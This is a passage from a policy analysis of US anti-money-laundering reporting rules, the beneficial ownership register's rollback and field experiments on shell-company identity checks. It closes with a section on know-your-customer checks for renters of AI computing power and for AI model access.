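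FinCEN has no performance goals for CTRs, although they make up about three-quarters of the reports it receives under the Bank Secrecy Act. It collects data on which CTRs people open but doesn't use that data to evaluate the requirement. Instead, it relies mainly on surveys of users, which GAO had earlier found unreliable. In the survey for fiscal 2025, 91% of respondents who searched the database found the information valuable. FinCEN warns that the results may be less useful because response rates were low and nobody analyzed who failed to respond.

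The form has a similar problem on a smaller scale. FinCEN added a field for gender after law enforcement agencies said it would help their searches. Filers complete it on 77% of forms, but about 60% of agencies rarely or never use it.

### Why nobody knows what suspicious activity reports achieve

SAR filings have grown much faster than CTR filings. Judge and Kashyap count just over 60,000 SARs in 1996, 280,000 in 2002, 1.7 million in 2014 and 3.6 million in 2022. The accounting firm Forvis Mazars, in *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), cites FinCEN data showing more than 4.1 million for 2025, up 8% in a year. FinCEN's own annual review gives higher figures, 4.3 million for fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million for fiscal 2025. The difference is too large to result only from using fiscal rather than calendar years, so growth rates calculated by combining the two series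 would be unreliable.

More types of business now have to file suspicious activity reports, and banks file far more of them than they used to. There may be more fraud, banks may have become better at detecting it, or some of the growth may be defensive filing. Judge and Kashyap found it hard to tell from the available data which explanation is right.

Investigators look at SARs much more often than at CTRs. By December 2019, law enforcement agencies had reviewed at least 60% of all SARs filed, according to FinCEN. But FinCEN generally doesn't learn whether those reports helped.

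According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), FinCEN asked agencies for data on how the reports affected their cases and found that the agencies collected it inconsistently or not at all. Congress then ordered the Justice Department to produce yearly statistics, including the extent to which arrests and convictions were related to the reports. The department's first attempt, in January 2022, contained none of the newly required statistics and consisted mostly of 12 agencies' descriptions of how they used the reports.

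The agencies had practical reasons for this gap. An investigator may read more than 100 reports in one case and find only some of them useful, and no law defines what it means to "use" one. The reports usually matter early in a case, by pointing investigators to bank records that later become evidence. Because SARs are confidential, prosecutors commonly don't cite them in court filings, so the case file may not show that a SAR led to the evidence. Justice Department officials told GAO that reconstructing how the reports were used would cost too much with their current systems.

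That objection is reasonable if the aim is to trace every report, but a random sample of closed cases would be much cheaper. IRS Criminal Investigation already tracked which of its investigations began with a bank report, and the Secret Service already counted how many of its investigations used one (313 in 2020 and 275 in 2021).

Suppose a bank's software has two rules for spotting suspicious customers, and each produces 500 reports a year. Reports from the first rule help convict 20 people, while reports from the second help convict nobody. If investigators told the bank this, it could drop or redesign the second rule and put the effort into better reports. If they didn't, the two rules would look equally good to the bank, and it would have good reason to keep both, because an examiner might penalise it for filing too little.

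FinCEN has the same difficulty on a national scale. To estimate how effective a report was, it would need to know whether anyone used it, what they did as a result, whether the same thing would have happened without it, and how much crime this prevented. Access logs show only the first of these, and only roughly. Better records of outcomes would still not show what would have happened without the report, but an evaluator needs them to begin the estimate.

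### What compliance costs

Official figures on the cost to banks are limited. For its 2020 report, GAO estimated what 11 banks and credit unions spent directly on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act in 2018. The totals ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million. They came to about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest institutions and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Checking customers' identities accounted for 29% of the cost on average, and reporting for 28%. Eleven institutions are too few to represent the industry.

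Estimates of the cost of filing one CTR vary widely. FinCEN's figures imply an average of about $3.40, or roughly $73 million for the 21.5 million reports filed in fiscal 2025. Three representatives of banks and credit unions told GAO that FinCEN's estimates were reasonable. Others gave figures from $10 to $81, and many said FinCEN had left out the time managers spend checking the forms. If investigators open 5.4% of reports, each report they open costs filers about $63 at FinCEN's estimate, $185 at $10 per report and $1,500 at $81. These amounts are somewhat too high if agencies open many more reports on their own systems.

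Much larger totals circulate, usually from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Judge and Kashyap cite a survey by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, that put the worldwide cost of financial crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022. That total covers more than the American reporting rules, and a vendor benefits if banks believe compliance is expensive.

### Seizure rates and success stories

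The harshest critics compare the money authorities take from criminals with the money criminals make. The policy researcher Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), estimated that the rules reduce criminal finances by less than 0.1%, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what authorities recover. Judge and Kashyap cite two other estimates of the share of illicit money the system catches: 0.2% from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime in 2011, and 1.1% from Europol, the European Union's police agency, in 2016.

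All these percentages depend on total criminal income, which is unknown because criminals don't report it. For the same work by the authorities, $2 billion in seizures is a rate of 0.2% if criminals made $1 trillion and 1% if they made $200 billion.

A seizure rate can also fall when a control works. Suppose criminals launder $100 billion a year and the authorities seize $1 billion, or 1%. A new rule then deters half of the launderers, including most of the careless ones, and seizures drop to $250 million out of $50 billion. The seizure rate has halved to 0.5%, even though the rule has cut laundering in half.

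This weakens Pol's conclusion but doesn't refute it. If the seizure rate is around 1% or less, few launderers can be very afraid of losing their money. The rules could still deter them through fear of prison or by making laundering slower and more expensive, but somebody would have to show that they do. Judge and Kashyap point out both flaws in seizure rates and still conclude that estimates this low show significant room for improvement.

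Defenders of the rules point to how often investigators use the reports. GAO estimated in 2020 that 72% of staff who conducted investigations at six federal agencies had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in that work between 2015 and 2018. Among staff who started new investigations, 59% had used the reports for that purpose. About 57% of the 5,257 people GAO surveyed responded. GAO chose agencies that searched the database of reports heavily, so the results are weak evidence about police forces elsewhere.

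The tax investigators' figures are even higher. According to FinCEN, the investigators searched the database in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025. In 88.6% of the investigations they recommended for prosecution over the latest three years, the main subject had at least one report on file. These cases had a conviction rate of 98% and an average sentence of 42 months.

But FinCEN doesn't say how many similar people who were not under investigation also had a report on file. If 80% did, then 88.6% is unremarkable, because most people who handle a lot of cash would be in the database anyway. The reports would be much better at pointing to offenders if the figure were 10%. FinCEN also doesn't give the conviction rate for cases without any reports, so we can't conclude from the 98% that reports make convictions more likely.

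The share of investigations that began with a report is more informative, although some of them might have begun later without one. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of the tax investigators' new cases began with a report. Of those cases, 89% began with a SAR and 9% with a CTR, so SARs started about 10% of all new cases and CTRs about 1%.

Judge and Kashyap also consider what the system missed. In 2009, the American tax authority offered lower penalties to people who revealed secret offshore accounts. More than 100,000 taxpayers came forward under this and related programmes and paid over $11 billion in back taxes, interest and penalties. The reporting rules had been in force for nearly forty years by then, and a great deal of money had still gone undetected. These figures don't show how much more people would have hidden without the rules.

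### Good laws and poor results

International assessments measure compliance and effectiveness separately. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, sends experts to review each country. They rate how well the country's laws meet FATF's 40 recommendations and how far the country achieves 11 practical outcomes, such as supervising banks properly and prosecuting launderers.

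FATF (2022) combined the ratings of 120 jurisdictions. On average, 76% had laws that were at least largely compliant with a given recommendation, up from 36% in 2012, but only 21% achieved a given outcome to a substantial or high degree. The gap existed in rich financial centres too. FATF's own members averaged 85% for compliance and 43% for effectiveness, while other countries averaged 73% and 14%. Results were especially poor for preventive measures in the private sector, such as checking customers and reporting suspicions, for which 97% of countries were rated low or moderate. FATF complained that many countries still took a "tick box" approach to passing laws.

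The way FATF counted widens the gap between the legal and effectiveness ratings. It updated the legal ratings when countries passed new laws after their reviews, but it took the effectiveness ratings from the original reviews. A country that improved both its laws and its policing after its review might therefore receive credit only for the laws. New laws also take time to have an effect, and some countries had finished their first assessment of national risks less than six months before the experts arrived.

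The 21% comes from experts' judgments of whether banks, supervisors and prosecutors seem to be doing the right things. The experts don't compare the amount of laundering with what it would have been otherwise, so the figure doesn't measure efficacy either. Judge and Kashyap add that many of the people who represent countries at FATF are deeply involved in the existing system. The ratings do show that adopting the required laws is a poor guide to how well a country carries them out, even in the opinion of FATF, which wrote the standards.

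### Better than nothing, but which parts?

Judge and Kashyap conclude that the American rules are better than none, based partly on the surveys and the tax investigators' figures and partly on uses of the reports that have little to do with seizures. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for example, FinCEN analysed about 7,000 reports and found 454 that described transactions linked to Russian oligarchs, high-ranking officials or people under sanctions. It used them to advise banks on how such people were hiding assets. Judge and Kashyap concede that comparing the rules with having none involves speculation, partly because the law restricts what agencies can disclose about how they use the reports.

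Their verdict is plausible, since investigators who can look up a suspect's bank in a database save weeks or months of work. But it concerns the system as a whole, and a regulator has to decide whether to keep each requirement. GAO's two surveys suggest that the main reports may differ in value. In the 2020 survey, at least 74% of staff who used bank reports of any kind said they had no other source for the information or only a less efficient one. In the 2024 survey, 64% of agencies said they could have replaced CTRs with SARs and worked about as efficiently. The surveys put different questions to different groups, so this comparison isn't conclusive. But if both are roughly right, most of the benefit comes from SARs, and the system could be well worth having even though CTRs, the most common reports, add little.

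## How financial crime controls have been reviewed and removed since 2020

On 1 January 2021, Congress passed the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which gave the Treasury a year to review the main reporting rules and created a national register of company owners. The Treasury has since kept the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions and exempted American companies from the register. It based neither decision on a measurement of how much crime the requirement prevented.

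### Reviews without results

Three sections of the Act required reviews by January 2022. Section 6204 required the Treasury to look for ways to streamline CTRs and SARs, and section 6205 required it to decide whether to change the dollar thresholds for both reports. Section 6216 required a wider search for outdated or redundant regulations.

In March 2026, more than four years after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* (2026) listed sections 6204 and 6205 among the provisions with no public sign of progress towards new rules. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, had told Congress in September 2025 that the bureau was exploring ways to streamline both reports. The wider review could not have finished on time, because FinCEN asked for public comments in December 2021 and accepted them until February 2022.

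Section 6205 also required the Treasury to re-evaluate its findings on the thresholds every five years for a decade. The first five years ended in January 2026 with no public sign that the Treasury had made any findings.

FinCEN had some excuse. The Act authorised money for the work but did not appropriate it, and the same small bureau had to build the ownership register. FinCEN also dropped work that would have added controls. In April 2025, it withdrew a plan to extend the reporting rules to antiquities dealers, which Congress had ordered. It also withdrew two measures that banks might have welcomed, a pilot scheme for sharing SARs with their foreign branches and a process for asking FinCEN in advance whether it would take action over a particular practice. A wish to protect existing controls would not by itself explain dropping the antiquities rule, and overwork or changing priorities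 explain this record at least as well.

### A duty to run an effective programme

Since 1992, American law has described a bank's anti-money-laundering programme by four components: internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent testing. These are all things a bank does, and the existing rule requires even the independent testing only "for compliance", so a bank could have all four without catching anyone.

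FinCEN has tried for several years to make effectiveness part of the rule. In September 2020, it asked whether it should define an effective programme as one that manages the bank's risks, meets the reporting rules and gives the authorities highly useful information. The last condition is at least partly about results. Many of the 111 comments supported the general idea, but banks worried about the extra work and about examiners who interpret the rules differently. A second proposal, in July 2024, focused on procedure again and would have required a documented risk assessment and board approval.

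FinCEN (2026) published a third version in April, with the stated aim of "more effective outcomes" for financial institutions, law enforcement and national security agencies. The proposal keeps the four components and would require banks to build them around an assessment of their own risks and spend more effort on higher-risk customers. It also separates establishing a programme from maintaining it. This is useful because a bank can neglect a well-designed programme or carefully follow a badly designed one.

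Three banking regulators joined FinCEN in April, and the Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), the Federal Reserve would concentrate enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures rather than "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. Filing one report a week late would presumably fall into the second group, while running software that ignored every transfer from one branch for a year would probably fall into the first.

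Under this part of the proposal, a bank that no longer expects a fine for an isolated mistake could stop reporting doubtful cases, as in Takáts's model. Reports should improve if defensive filing is now common, but if it is rare, weaker enforcement might only lead banks to monitor less. The next head of an agency would also find a regulation harder to reverse than the memorandum that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency leaked in 2005.

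Few agencies record how they used a bank's reports, so it is doubtful that "effective" would then mean anything measurable. Supervisors would therefore have to keep judging how a bank has designed and run its programme, though with more attention to risk and less to small errors.

FinCEN could measure outcomes across the whole system and use them to decide what to require, even though there are good reasons not to grade individual banks on outcomes. A bank doesn't decide which cases the police pursue, and if supervisors judged it by convictions, it might report only the easy cases.

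### The thresholds that nobody changed

The April proposal did not change the reporting thresholds. In a letter to FinCEN published by the House Financial Services Committee (2026), committee chairman French Hill and subcommittee chairman Warren Davidson supported the shift towards a risk-based approach but wrote that they were "deeply disappointed" by the omission. They cited GAO's finding that 5.4% of CTRs had been accessed.

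Their other figures are weaker. They put the annual cost of compliance at $59 billion, a figure from a study for LexisNexis Risk Solutions, the vendor behind the worldwide estimate that Judge and Kashyap cite. They also wrote that 4% of SARs lead to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, citing a 2018 report by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. An investigator can learn from a report without contacting the bank, so the 4% is compatible with FinCEN's statement that agencies had reviewed at least 60% of SARs.

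Earlier in 2026, the committee had advanced the Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act, which would raise the thresholds and link them to inflation. Linking them would stop inflation from eroding the real value of the cash threshold, but investigators would lose most of the currency transaction reports they now open. The bill was not yet law when Hill and Davidson wrote in June, and in late October Morrison Foerster still described the new programme rules as proposals.

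### The register of company owners

Suppose investigators trace stolen money to an account in the name of an American company. Most states require companies to file reports, but these may name only a manager or director, who need not own or control the company. Finding the person who does can take a long time.

The Corporate Transparency Act, part of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, was meant to shorten the search for a company's owners. It required companies to give FinCEN the name, date of birth, address and identity document number of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who held at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it. Companies also had to report later changes. The public could not see the register, but law enforcement agencies could apply to search it.

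FinCEN expected the reporting duty to cover 32.6 million existing companies and 5 million new ones a year. It estimated the labour cost of the initial reports at $21.7 billion in the first year, or about $670 per company.

Reporting began in January 2024, and most existing companies had until January 2025 to file. In December 2024, a federal court in Texas suspended the deadlines nationwide, and a second court order followed in January. By 18 February 2025, neither order was in effect. But on 2 March, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the reporting requirement against American citizens or companies, and an interim rule later that month exempted them.

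The final rule followed in August 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a victory for common sense and small businesses (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

The courts delayed the register but did not abolish it. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* notes that a federal appeals court upheld the Act in December 2025, although the challengers have asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

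### What anyone knew about the register's value

Six federal agencies were the first to use the register, in a pilot scheme. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) reports that their monthly searches rose from June to September 2024, fell sharply in October and generally stayed low until at least March 2026. The Postal Inspection Service and IRS Criminal Investigation ended their access in mid-2025, and the FBI's agreement lapsed in February 2026.

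FinCEN blamed the low number of searches on lawsuits, changes to the programme and the interim rule. These may explain why searches stayed low, but not why they fell in October, because the court orders and rule changes that GAO lists came in December 2024 or later. Agents may have tried the system over the summer and found too little in it, since most companies had not yet had to file. They may also have found it unhelpful. We cannot tell from the number of searches which explanation is right, or whether any search led to an owner whom agents would otherwise have missed.

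The official checks on the register did not cover that question either. FinCEN reviewed samples of searches each month to see whether agents had proper reasons for them, and found no problems. Congress ordered GAO to audit the register every year for seven years, but those audits cover how well FinCEN protects the data.

In the interim rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), FinCEN wrote that it had not yet been able to do the "robust quantitative analysis" needed to value the information, and that its estimates so far had been "partially speculative". Yet the Act allowed the Treasury to exempt companies only if their reports "would not be highly useful" to law enforcement and national security agencies and would not serve the public interest. The Treasury Secretary made both findings, and the Attorney General and the Secretary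 of Homeland Security agreed in writing. Their agreement is some evidence, because their departments include several of the register's users, but it was a judgement rather than a test result.

The Treasury's reasons were mostly about cost. Nearly all the companies affected were small and law-abiding, and banks would continue to ask corporate customers who owned them. The Treasury also considered foreign companies riskier, and FinCEN supported this view by citing a FATF study in which most cases with shell companies included a foreign one. The study is weak evidence for exempting only American companies, because its cases were international and an American shell company is foreign in every other country.

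The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy estimated that the exemption would save small businesses $6.7 billion a year. By that estimate, the American part of the register was worth keeping only if it prevented at least that much harm each year, and nobody knew whether it would have.

Supporters of the register replied that Congress had plainly meant to include American companies. Senators Charles Grassley, a Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, wrote that no evidence in the record supported exempting all of them. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) describes recent cases in which criminals used shell companies to launder money from drugs, fraud and cybercrime. GAO recommended that the Treasury find ways to address the gap in ownership information, and the Treasury disagreed. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting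 Rule* reports that 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026 to overturn the exemption.

These supporters had no measurement of the register's effect either. The cases GAO describes show that shell companies do harm, but not how much of it the register would have prevented, because a launderer could have given FinCEN a false name or listed a cousin as the owner.

### FATF's low rating

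FATF published a new evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026, based on a visit in March. According to *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion article that quotes the report at length, FATF rated the effectiveness of American ownership transparency as Low, the bottom grade and the same as in 2016. FATF placed the country in enhanced follow-up, its closer form of monitoring, and gave it three years to carry out the main recommendations.

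The assessors objected that the United States had not shown that the narrower register was proportionate to the risks. They estimated that it would cover 11,667 foreign companies a year, compared with the 32 million companies in the original plan. They also noted that nobody checks the information companies submit.

The rest of the evaluation was much more favourable. The United States did well on nine of the 11 practical outcomes, and the only other Low rating was for the supervision of lawyers, accountants, estate agents and similar businesses. Two accounts of the evaluation were accurate but incomplete. The Treasury's November press release presented it as recognition that the American system was effective. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) led with the weaknesses.

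FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the separate grade for the law on company ownership by two steps in March 2024, but the latest evaluation lowered it by one.

| Date of assessment | State of the register | Rating of the law | Rating of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Did not exist | Non-compliant | Low |
| March 2024 | Open for under three months | Largely compliant | Not reassessed |
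| March 2026 | Foreign companies only | Partially compliant | Low |

FATF upgraded the United States in 2024, about three months before the first pilot agency could search the register, so the upgrade was for having the rule. The two Low ratings for effectiveness don't measure what the register achieved either, because FATF's assessors gave one before it existed and the other after the Treasury had exempted about 99% of the companies it was meant to cover.

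### Fewer ownership checks at banks

When the Treasury exempted American companies, it argued that banks' own ownership checks would reduce the risk. Since 2018, banks had been required to identify a company's owners every time it opened a new account. In February 2026, FinCEN relaxed this rule, so a bank now has to check only when a company opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the earlier information, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. In November 2026, FinCEN proposed ending the repeat checks.

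The banks objected to repeating the same checks. A builder who opens a separate account for each of five projects, for example, would have had to prove the same ownership five times. The 2020 Act had required the Treasury to remove unnecessary or duplicative burdens of this kind.

The risk comes from combining the two cuts. Suppose a company opens a bank account in 2024, and in 2026 its owner sells the company to a fraudster who opens a second account. Under the old rules, the bank would have asked again who owned the company, and the company would have had to report the sale to FinCEN. Now the bank need not ask unless something makes it suspicious, and FinCEN receives no report. Each cut looks modest if the other safeguard remains, so the Treasury would need to assess them together. Nobody has published an estimate of their joint effect.

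### Why the register fell and the cash report survived

Investigators left most CTRs unopened too, so low use alone does not explain the different outcomes. Legal power does not explain them either, because the Treasury set the $10,000 threshold by regulation and could raise it the same way. The change of administration in January 2025 clearly mattered, and FinCEN cited the new president's order to cut regulation when it exempted American companies. But that order gave the Treasury just as much reason to relax the CTR rule.

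A likelier explanation is that the two requirements differed in who had to comply with them and who defended them. The register imposed a new duty on millions of small businesses, some of which went to court. Banks had already built the software and hired the staff to file CTRs, and law enforcement agencies defended those reports. The register had few established users, and half of the pilot agencies had left before the final rule. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only two cases.

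The repeal weakens Judge and Kashyap's description of American anti-money-laundering law as a largely one-way ratchet. But it is a poor test of lock-in, because the Treasury stopped enforcing the duty after 14 months, before vendors, examiners and investigators depended on it. No comparable repeal has yet applied to a reporting rule that banks have followed for decades.

Researchers could still test how useful the register would have been to investigators. It held about 16.4 million reports in March 2026, nearly all from American companies. A researcher with access could take closed investigations in which agents eventually discovered who owned an American company, look up each company in the register, and count how often the right person appears and estimate how much time that would have saved. This would not measure deterrence, and many companies never filed, but it would be better evidence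 than either side had in 2025.

FinCEN plans to delete the reports about Americans. It cites privacy, data security and public trust as reasons to remove personal details that the law no longer requires, and many commenters on the interim rule had asked for this. The plan needs approval from the National Archives, which took comments until 30 November 2026, and the states that sued over the exemption are also trying to stop the deletion. FinCEN could run the comparison on a sample before deleting the reports, which would meet most of the privacy concerns and still provide some evidence.

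## Identity checks on customers of computing power and AI models

A shell company, which has a legal identity but no real business, can rent computer chips as well as open a bank account. Its owner might want to train a dangerous model, or to use chips that US law bars from export to the owner's country. Governments and AI companies have therefore borrowed the know-your-customer (KYC) check from finance, where researchers have tested part of it on thousands of firms.

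### What each step can catch

Suppose a company called Larkfield Research asks a cloud provider (a firm that rents out computers over the internet) for 2,000 AI chips for three months. A full check has six steps.

The provider first collects Larkfield's name, registration papers and address, and the names and birth dates of its directors and owners. This stops customers who refuse to give a name, but not those willing to lie.

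The provider then checks the answers against passports and government registers. These checks can catch invented people and crude forgeries, but may miss a good forgery or a genuine but borrowed passport. Registers help only if somebody has checked their contents. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) note in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that the British company register, which required no proof, listed an owner named Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven".

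The third step is to find the real owner. Larkfield's director may have a real passport and still be acting for somebody else. The passport proves who the director is, but not that the director owns the company. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) point out in *Behavioral Institutionalism* that a firm has to verify both.

Next, the provider screens the names against official lists, such as the US Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American technology. Screening catches known offenders who use their own names, but it misses anyone not yet listed and flags honest people who share a name with someone on a list.

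The provider then assigns Larkfield a risk level, based on its country, its funding and how much computing power it wants, and asks riskier customers for more proof. This step directs staff to the customers who need attention, but it catches nobody by itself and fails if staff treat everybody alike.

Finally, the provider monitors Larkfield's usage. This can reveal a change after the first checks, for instance if Larkfield said it would run an existing model but appears to be training a new one. But providers usually see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, not the customer's data, so a harmful project can look just like a harmless one of the same size.

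The later steps depend on the earlier ones. If Larkfield named a false owner and the provider believed it, the provider will screen the wrong name and may assign the wrong level of risk.

### Asking 3,773 firms for an untraceable company

The best measurement of these checks comes from firms that set up companies for clients. For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 different consultants around 2010 and 2011 and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 such firms in 182 countries. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm would need. FATF's international standards require that authorities be able to trace a company to its real owner, so in practice the firm setting it up has to identify its client.

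The researchers chose at random which email each firm received, so differences in the replies should reflect the emails rather than the firms. In the low-risk version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who lived in Saudi Arabia and worked for Muslim charities. Other versions added to the basic email a sentence that cited the FATF rule, mentioned penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

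In the international sample, which included only a few American firms, 22% of the firms that replied asked for no identity document. Another 26% asked for something weaker than the researchers' standard for full compliance, a certified copy of an official photo document.

| Email | No reply | Refused | Asked for certified ID | Asked for weaker ID | Asked for no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
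| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
| Cited the FATF rule | 48.6% | 9.2% | 16.9% | 16.4% | 9.0% |
| Mentioned penalties | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% | 19.3% | 7.6% |
| Offered extra money | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |

A customer who looked like a corrupt official could get an untraceable company about as easily as a low-risk consultant from Norway could. Findley and colleagues measure this with a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach before one offers a company without asking for identification. The count was 11.5 for the low-risk customer, 11.3 for the customer who looked like a corruption risk and 18.5 for the one who looked like a terrorism risk.

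Firms reacted to risk mostly by not answering. Most of the silence had nothing to do with risk, since 91% of the firms in the international sample that had never replied also ignored a harmless follow-up question from Findley and colleagues. But the researchers assigned emails to firms at random, so the terrorism profile itself probably accounts for most of the 13-point rise in silence. Firms that did answer were no stricter than usual. About 34% of those that replied to the low-risk customer wanted certified documents, compared with 33% for the corruption risk and 37% for the terrorism risk.

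Telling firms about the rule made no clear difference, so ignorance does not seem to be the main problem. Offering extra money significantly reduced the share asking for certified documents, from 18.9% to 14.2%, which Findley and colleagues take as a sign that some firms can be bribed. But the share asking for no documents also fell, though not significantly, so the money didn't make an untraceable company easier to get.

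Untraceable companies were easiest to get from firms in rich countries, where a customer had to approach 7.8 firms on average, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens. In a separate American sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no identification. Mentioning enforcement by the American tax authority cut the share of all approaches that got this response from 11.1% to 7.6%. Firms may pay more attention to an enforcer they know than to a distant international body.

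The American result is weak evidence that mandates fail, because the United States didn't regulate these firms. They ignored an international standard that no domestic regulator enforced. Several countries that did regulate such firms had near-perfect records, which suggests that a mandate can at least make firms ask for documents.

The experiment tested little more than the first step of the check. The researchers bought no companies and submitted no documents, so they measured whether firms complied, but not whether the checks worked, such as whether a firm would have noticed a forged passport.

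### The repeat and the test of banks

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Governments had tightened their ownership rules in the meantime, but the results show no sign of improvement. The share of approaches that produced an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that met a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Findley and colleagues treat the comparison as tentative because they searched harder for firms the second time and the industry had changed, so it doesn't establish a decline.

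The same paper compares the first experiment's results with a database of national laws. In 2010, firms tended to be more compliant in places with stricter written rules, but the rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance.

Cloud providers are more like banks, which are large and have compliance departments, than like small firms that sell companies. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman legally set up real shell companies in countries with different reputations and emailed banks around the world to ask for corporate accounts. They sent more than 15,000 emails to about 5,000 banks, and varied the business revenue they mentioned from $500,000 to $30 million. In the 2021 draft, they report that 22.7% of the emails received a reply.

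Banks barely distinguished between safe and risky customers, and they did not respond to the amount of money at all. Findley and colleagues conclude that the rules "don't work". The abstract published with the data, *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, is milder and describes banks as "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects. This seems fairer, since the draft reports that banks refused the terrorism profile significantly more often. But a risk-based check requires banks to ask such customers for more proof, and banks tended to accept or reject them outright instead.

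Findley and colleagues suggest that large organisations follow routines. A bank clerk with a standard reply for new corporate customers will send it to almost all of them, whatever the manual says about risk. Cloud companies also handle customers through standard procedures, so they could easily develop the same habit.

### Proposals and rules for AI

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, October 2023) proposed that the American government require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to run know-your-customer checks. The checks would apply only to customers who use enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models, and the government would regularly review that threshold. Providers already record how many hours each customer uses each chip for billing, so they could track the total without looking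 at customers' data. They might issue warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off a customer who reached it without passing the check.

Under Egan and Heim's proposed scheme, providers would identify each company and its owners, ask what the computing was for, watch for unexpected changes in use and report high-risk customers to the government. They would also keep records of whom they had served or turned away. Egan and Heim took most of this from bank rules. Nobody had yet run the scheme, so they had no results from which to estimate how well it would work.

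They expected the new federal register of company owners to make it harder for customers to hide behind shell companies, but the Treasury has since exempted American companies from the register. An investigator who doubts what an American customer told a cloud provider has therefore lost one way to check.

The Commerce Department had been working on a broader version. In a January 2021 executive order meant to combat cyberattacks, President Trump told the department to make cloud providers verify who opened accounts. In January 2024, it proposed a rule that would require American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could assist such attacks. It had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump returned to office and revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting requirement. Proposed rules are not binding,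 so this one produced no checks whose effect researchers could measure.

Under American export rules, some data centres can no longer avoid the question of who owns their customers. In November 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies when the data centre provides them with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the rule's measure of computing capacity, which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

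This rule is binding and took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop customers from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries, but its announcement includes no estimate of how much computing power they had obtained that way. Calculating how well the rule works would require that estimate and a measurement of how much customers still obtain under the rule.

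Whether a supplier has broken the rule also depends on what it knew. American export law treats deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, so a supplier can't escape the rule by refusing to ask. But a supplier that checks honestly and misses a hidden Chinese parent company may not have broken the rule, even though the chips still serve the customer the rule was meant to exclude.

Hidden or distant ownership is already a practical problem. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance on older licensing rules amid questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia chips without the required licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). Such a subsidiary can be a real company with a real office and accurate documents, so only the ownership check would show why it needs a licence.

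An earlier rule, in force since January 2026, makes KYC a condition of a licensing policy that exporters can choose whether to use. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, reports that BIS will consider licences to sell certain chips to China case by case if the exporter meets conditions that include customer checks and safeguards on remote access.

AI developers also check customers on their own initiative. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI introduced a process in which organisations show a government-issued identity document to use some of its advanced models through its programming interface. In trusted-access programmes, a developer offers a sensitive capability, such as help with finding security flaws, only to customers who show who they are and why they need it. The developer can change or end such a programme at any time, which makes lock-in less likely but also lets the developer drop a useful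 check when it becomes inconvenient.

An outside team could test a developer's identity checks by applying with prepared false identities, with the developer's permission, and counting how many the developer accepted. The number of applicants turned away does not measure how well the checks work, because some of those applicants may have been honest and some of the dishonest ones may have found the same help elsewhere.

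### Why most flags are wrong

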